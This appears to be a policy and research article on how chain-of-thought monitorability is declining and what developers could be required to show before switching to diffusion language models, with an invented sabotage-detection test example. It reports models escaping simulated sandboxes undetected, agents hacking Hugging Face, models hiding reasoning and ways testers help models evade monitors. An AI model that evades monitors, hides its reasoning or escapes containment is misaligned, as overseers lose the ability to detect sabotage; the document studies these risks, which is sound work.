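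The researchers measured how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control one, since both abilities should make it harder to monitor. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase control. Because architecture can affect reasoning without written steps, OpenAI's denial about Astra's control over its reasoning doesn't settle whether the design helped it reason without writing.

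Researchers measure how well pretraining has taught a model to predict text by its perplexity, usually as a logarithm:

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The formula averages the negative log-probability the model gives to each of $N$ correct tokens, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures on its main evaluation set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

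The timing may help explain why monitoring looked so promising in 2025. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most progress came from later training, especially for reasoning. Models were getting better largely by writing more. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which would let a model do more before it had to write anything. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

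draganover gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with stronger reasoning without a chain of thought. This is a correlation, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. The link from these abilities to actual monitoring is also loose. In separate tests that Инк describes, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. That fits the mixed results in *The First Few Tokens Matter*.

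Other causes may contribute. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines rewards that don't accurately capture what the developer wants, and lists several other possible causes, including training against a monitor and accidentally letting the system that grades answers see the reasoning. These problems could also affect diffusion models, since developers can train them by reinforcement learning.

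### The same trend at other companies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found signs of the trend beyond OpenAI. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a shorter account.

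One experiment gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives these results:

- **GPT-6 Astra:** problems that would take a student about 40 minutes
- **The best earlier model tested:** problems that would take about 6 minutes

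An independent estimate supports this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes for the length of task that Astra could complete half the time without written reasoning, with a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved almost everything in the test suite. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

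Astra improved especially on tasks that require several steps in a row, such as looking up one item to find the next. A looped network might help most with such tasks, but better pretraining could also let a model do more within the same number of layers, so we can't tell from this result whether looping or pretraining was responsible.

The institute also asked models to leave particular information out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models conceal information in ordinary use.

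A third experiment tested monitors that could see models' actions but not their reasoning. The institute told the models to break out of simulated secure environments. In the weakest of these, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

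Diffusion decoding would not directly affect a monitor that reads only actions. But this result makes the loss of readable reasoning more serious, because action monitoring is the obvious fallback. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the previous version.

### What a moving baseline means for a developer

On current evidence, diffusion decoding is not the main reason monitorability is falling. The best-documented falls are in models that their developers have not described as diffusion models, and the one direct comparison between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 found no clear difference. But diffusion models don't yet match the strongest reasoning models, so nobody knows how monitorable a diffusion model as capable as Astra would be.

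Diffusion could also add to the decline. A model converted from a strong autoregressive one would probably inherit its ability to reason without writing the steps down, and the extra denoising steps would give it more room to do so. Comparing only these two models could hide how far monitorability had already fallen before the conversion, but if the diffusion model is compared with a much older one, changes that came from pretraining could look like effects of diffusion.

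A developer could separate these effects by testing two generations of a model, each with both decoding methods. The monitor would have to stay the same throughout, because a better monitor could disguise a decline. These scores are invented:

| | Autoregressive decoding | Diffusion decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Newer model | 0.65 | 0.55 |

With autoregressive decoding, monitorability falls by 0.15 in the newer model. Diffusion lowers it by only 0.03 in the older model but by 0.10 in the newer one, so testing only the older model would have been falsely reassuring. Such a pattern is plausible because a model that needs less written reasoning may settle more of its answer within one canvas.

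Also comparing responses of similar length, as OpenAI did with Astra, would help show how much of any fall in monitorability comes from shorter reasoning.

Some of the loss from shorter reasoning may be avoidable. At the speeds in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, DiffusionGemma could write Gemma 4's average of 7,207 tokens in about 5 seconds, while Gemma 4 would need about 24 seconds even with multi-token prediction. A developer could therefore train a diffusion model to write longer reasoning and still keep a large speed advantage. The extra text would help a monitor only if it contained evidence that the shorter reasoning left out.

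## What developers could be required to show before switching

The July 2025 paper recommends that developers weigh monitorability when they choose an architecture, but it doesn't specify how much evidence they need or who should check it. Several later proposals partly answer these questions, but they can lead to opposite decisions about the same diffusion model.

### From a stated preference to a safety case

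The mildest proposal comes from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In January 2026, it recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until tools for interpreting a network's internals offer similar insight. For example, a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The Forum's brief also allows other considerations to override its recommendations.

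DiffusionGemma only partly fits this preference. It has to write text to carry a calculation from one canvas to the next, but it can take up to 48 steps within a canvas. A developer could also argue that Engels and colleagues' methods for reading its vectors already provide similar insight. The larger problem is that all else is not equal, because developers would switch to diffusion for its speed. The brief doesn't specify how much loss of legibility a fourfold speedup would justify.

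The cost of keeping reasoning readable, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the "monitorability tax", is central to their *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025). They describe a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit if all developers kept reasoning readable, but each developer could fear losing to a competitor that didn't. The size of the tax, compared with the benefit to society, determines whether voluntary agreements between companies would be enough or whether governments would need domestic rules or an international agreement. They also want governments to prepare ways of checking compliance before any such policy exists.

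How much speed a developer would give up by keeping an autoregressive model depends on where the model runs. Diffusion's speed advantage shrinks on a busy cloud service, so the developer would give up little, and a voluntary agreement not to switch might hold there. The pressure to switch is greatest among companies that sell quick replies and people who run models on their own machines, and an agreement between the largest developers would have the least influence over these groups.

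Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies for disclosure instead of restraint. They would:

1. Report externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, for example their opaque serial depth.
2. Share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and let outside experts review the unredacted results and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.
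3. Publish a policy that identifies risky architectures, states what evidence would clear one, and explains how the company trades performance against monitorability.

Outside reviewers might not need to see a secret design. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving whistleblowers a way to contact the reviewers could be enough. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. That threshold would probably exempt DiffusionGemma and the Mercury models that outsiders have tested. It would cover a strong diffusion prototype inside a leading company, when the company could still abandon the design fairly easily.

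Companies could also report how much a new design improves a model's performance without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves performance overall. Suppose earlier models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points they gained overall. A diffusion model that gained four points without it and two overall would stand out. This measure would be useful for DiffusionGemma because it doesn't depend on whether people count the self-conditioning vectors as readable.

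The most demanding proposal is by Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause a disaster. In Schulz's version, the developer shows first that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as escape from the company's servers, without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning that made the dangerous act possible. The chain of thought can contain irrelevant or unfaithful passages, as long as the model cannot work out how to do the dangerous thing without the monitor noticing.

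Diffusion complicates the first part because "without its chain of thought" no longer has an obvious meaning. Schulz warns that testers can overestimate a model's unaided ability if it moves its reasoning into the answer. They can also underestimate it if they remove computation the model normally uses, or if the model fails on purpose. Limiting DiffusionGemma to one denoising step, for example, would remove up to 47 passes.

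One solution is to base the test on what the monitor reads. If it reads only finished text, the developer should have to show that the model fails the dangerous tasks even with all its denoising steps, spare canvas positions and vectors available. If the monitor also reads the leading predictions at every step, the developer could count those as part of the chain of thought. That would make the first part of the safety case easier but the second harder, since the monitor would have to interpret those predictions too.

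For the second part, Schulz recommends giving the model more and more help to evade the monitor: a description of the monitor, strategies for hiding reasoning, unmonitored scratch space, automated searches for better strategies, and finally reinforcement learning. A monitor meant for wide deployment should withstand all of these except reinforcement learning, because the model will probably encounter text that describes evasion methods. A diffusion model may already have the scratch space, since a monitor that reads only finished text misses the drafts on the canvas.

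### A required score or a limit on architecture

These proposals leave open whether a binding rule should cover a model's test results or its design. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (August 2026), Evan Hubinger argued for covering test results, proposing that AI companies agree to use a model internally only if it cannot complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it.

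In such a test, the model receives an ordinary task and a secret, malicious side task. A monitor of similar ability watches for suspicious behavior, using the interpretability tools the company uses in practice. Testers try to get the model's best performance because they are measuring whether it could deceive the monitor, not whether it would choose to. Hubinger thinks hidden reasoning is dangerous almost entirely because it helps sabotage go unnoticed. People who believe they can audit a new architecture should therefore be able to show it in these tests. A company whose model failed could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem.

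One respondent preferred a commitment not to train any models that reason in internal vectors. By the time a company can run the test, the respondent argued, it has already paid for the model and many of its staff want to release it. They could dispute whether the testers pushed the model too hard or whether an improved monitor is now good enough, and the respondent expected such disputes to end in favour of release. Changing the architecture would also mean repeating an expensive training run, so the company might instead use a little extra training to "fix" the score. The respondent's other main reason was that sabotage tests cover only the behaviours that someone has thought to look for, while readable reasoning can also reveal unexpected ones.

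Hubinger replied that getting a design removed from the next model would be easier once there was clear evidence against it. The respondent doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because a new architecture might barely change hidden reasoning at first but make it improve faster with each generation. The company could be committed to the design before anyone noticed.

The argument about cost is weaker for a converted diffusion model such as DiffusionGemma, which can still write one token at a time. If the model failed a sabotage test, its developer could return to autoregressive decoding without a new training run. A company that trained a large diffusion model from scratch might not have that option.

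An architecture limit can also be too lenient on some diffusion models and too strict on others. Under Redwood Research's rules, a strict ceiling on NLS depth would allow LLaDA-8B, which often commits to an answer before generating most of its reasoning, but exclude DiffusionGemma, which was about as monitorable as Gemma 4 in the only direct comparison.

Redwood Research describes an alternative that would count an intermediate state as readable only if the model outputs a few bits at a time. This would give both diffusion models a high depth, but it would give a low depth to a model that reasons in invented tokens with no human meaning, as long as it wrote them one by one.

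Another participant thought it feasible to ban architectures whose hidden serial depth can grow without limit, because that property has a precise mathematical definition. Such a ban would not cover DiffusionGemma, since its sampler stops after 48 steps and its vectors start empty on each canvas. A third participant considered terms such as "neuralese" too vague for binding rules and preferred Hubinger's proposal. That proposal would also restrain ordinary models that learn to do more reasoning without writing it out, which a limit on architectures would not.

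According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), some researchers see any step that might weaken monitoring as "crossing the Rubicon" and want a norm that companies never sacrifice monitorability for performance. For diffusion models, that norm would rule out accepting even a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in speed. It would be easier to defend against gradual erosion than a negotiated score, but it would also block a model only because nobody had tested it thoroughly.

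A minimum test score covers only the risks that the tests measure. The comparison of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 produced no results on sabotage, and its monitor had no access to words that DiffusionGemma had used and then erased. DiffusionGemma would have met a minimum score on those tests without anyone examining either risk.

The respondent who favoured an architecture limit asked why companies couldn't adopt both kinds of rule. Redwood Research's third request suggests one way to combine them: make the amount of testing a model needs depend on its design. A high depth would not ban DiffusionGemma, but its developer would have to meet a standard of evidence it had published earlier. Setting the standard before training would leave less room to argue about it once the company had a finished model to sell. This approach would not help with misbehaviour that the tests don't cover.

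### What existing commitments require

In March 2026, OpenAI committed to reporting how well its frontier models can control their reasoning, alongside their monitorability, and repeated its commitment not to train the chain of thought directly. In September, after Astra's monitorability fell, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo noted that the company did not explain how it would define the limit.

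OpenAI's pledge doesn't specifically protect written reasoning. The company says it could also monitor a model's internal activity or use "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct. OpenAI could therefore adopt a diffusion model with a poor chain of thought and still keep its pledge if another method worked well enough.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that he wants company safety policies to develop into widely mandated standards for continued AI development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic called for limits on AI development. As Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes them, these proposals concern how capable AI becomes and how quickly, not how models reason.

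Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor could ask for monitorability results, but the milestones do not include a minimum score or a limit on architecture. Google and Nvidia, which have both built text diffusion models, signed the accord, but Inception did not.

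The European Union comes closer to requiring evidence. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers evaluations, safeguards and external evaluators' findings, and must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. For a diffusion model, these samples would not show what happened between denoising steps, so a reviewer could not tell whether the answer or the reasoning came first.

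None of these commitments sets a minimum monitorability score or forbids an architecture. Davies and Bearman describe current monitorability disclosures as voluntary and based mainly on developers' private tests. They recommend that developers report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
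- how faithful the reasoning is
- how much harmful behaviour evades the monitor
- how much the reasoning helps a monitor that can already see the model's actions

For a diffusion model, the architectural details would need to include the canvas size, the rules for committing or replacing tokens, and any information besides tokens that passes between steps. Providing access to the raw reasoning would be a considerable change for Inception, which gives customers only an optional summary.

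### A replacement decision with invented numbers

The following example is invented, including its test design, thresholds and results. A software company uses an autoregressive model for both an autocomplete tool that suggests a few lines of code and an agent that edits and runs code by itself. The company wants to replace the model with a faster diffusion model in both products.

The company gives both models the same ordinary tasks and adjusts how long they reason until each completes about 70% of the tasks, so that a difference in monitoring is less likely to reflect only a difference in ability. It then adds secret sabotage tasks, such as inserting a security flaw. The same monitor reads the reasoning and actions of both models, and the company sets the monitor's threshold for each model so that it flags 2% of harmless runs. The score is the share of completed sabotage that the monitor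 catches, which is 90% for the old model.

The company applies stricter terms to the agent because no person checks each action before it happens. OpenAI draws a similar distinction. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

| | Autocomplete | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the output first | The programmer | Only the monitor |
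| Largest acceptable fall in detection | 10 points | 3 points |
| How testers help the model hide | A simple instruction | Optimised prompts, then fine-tuning |
| Sabotage with written reasoning blocked | No test required | The model must fail with all denoising steps available |

Suppose the company's agent completes 10 million runs a month and attempts serious sabotage in one of every 100,000, or 100 runs a month. The monitor would miss 10 of those attempts at 90% detection, 13 at 87% and 20 at 80%.

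The company approves the switch only if the test makes a fall larger than the margin unlikely. A result of "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small test can easily miss a real decline. The number of completed sabotage runs needed for each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(M-d)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected detection rates for the old and new models, $M$ is the margin, and $d$ is the true fall in detection. The company accepts a 5% chance of approving a model whose detection rate falls by exactly the margin, so $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. It wants a 90% chance of approving a model that is just as easy to monitor as the old one, so $z_\beta$ is 1.282 and $d$ is zero. The squared sum is about 8.564, and the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18:

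- **Autocomplete:** 8.564 × 0.18 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 155 runs per model
- **Agent:** 8.564 × 0.18 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,713 runs per model

If each model completes the sabotage in half its attempts, the agent test needs 3,426 attempts per model. With only 75 completed runs per model, the company could rule out only falls of about 14 points or more. If the diffusion model were truly one point worse, the company would need about 4,023 completed runs to have the same chance of approving it for the agent.

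Repeated runs of the same task are also less informative than runs of different tasks. If the company ran each task 10 times and the results had a correlation of 0.2 within each task, it would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many runs as it would if every run used a different task. Comparing the models task by task would offset some of that increase.

Suppose the tests produce these results:

| | Old model: sabotage caught | Diffusion model: sabotage caught | Observed fall | Upper limit of the fall (95% confidence) | Margin | Decision |
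|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 140 of 155 | 134 of 155 | 3.9 points | 9.8 points | 10 points | Switch |
| Agent | 1,542 of 1,713 | 1,508 of 1,713 | 2.0 points | 3.7 points | 3 points | Keep the old model |

The diffusion model passes the autocomplete test, although the observed fall is larger there than in the agent test. It fails the agent test because the company cannot rule out a fall of more than three points. The company could collect more data, but it should decide on the new sample size in advance. If it repeated the test until the model passed, a model exactly at the margin would have a 23% chance of approval within five attempts.

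An average could also hide the problem most specific to diffusion. An agent's long plans cover many canvases, but a short command and its justification may fit on the same one. The company should therefore require the model to pass a separate test, with enough runs of its own, on actions that fit on a single canvas.

The company should also keep comparing each new model with the original. If each new model were allowed to be three percentage points worse than the one before, detection could fall from 90% to 75% after five replacements without any model failing the test.

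After this result, the company could use diffusion for autocomplete and keep autoregressive decoding for the agent. It could also give the monitor the diffusion model's intermediate tokens and rerun the test on new tasks. A strict architecture limit would have barred the model from both products if its depth exceeded the limit. Redwood Research's proposal would have required the company to publish the evidence but left the decision to the company.

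### Whether the rules are worth the lost speed

A company could reasonably object that such rules have definite drawbacks and an uncertain benefit. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 40 calls, Mercury 2 saved more than three minutes compared with Claude Haiku 4.5. No study has shown that a three-point difference in detection would prevent a serious incident. Rules could also slow useful work, including defence against other AI systems, which Pachocki considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. If only one company followed the rules, it might lose customers to a competitor that did not.

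The best evidence for the benefit comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. This supports using a monitor and keeping the reasoning readable, but doesn't justify any particular score. One participant in the discussion of Hubinger's proposal cited recent oversight failures as a reason to doubt companies' claims that they could catch sabotage at all.

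But testing would cost little compared with the harm an unmonitored agent could do. If each attempt in the hypothetical agent test produced 20,000 tokens, the two models would generate about 137 million tokens in total. At Claude Haiku 4.5's price of $5 per million output tokens, that would cost about $685, excluding the inputs, the monitor and the work of designing the tasks. The company would lose speed only where it could not rule out a meaningful decline, and it could recover some of that speed by having a diffusion model draft text for an autoregressive model to check. A common standard would also reduce the competitive disadvantage, a reason OpenAI gave for industry-wide rules in its November proposal.

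This reply supports required tests better than it supports a ban on an architecture, because a ban would impose the burden even if the model turned out to be easy to monitor. The reply is also weaker for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. If a model cannot complete the sabotage tasks even with its full chain of thought and serious help from testers, its developer can argue that it is safe without a monitor. This argument might work for a small autocomplete model, but the developer would have to repeat the test as the model improved or gained access to new tools.
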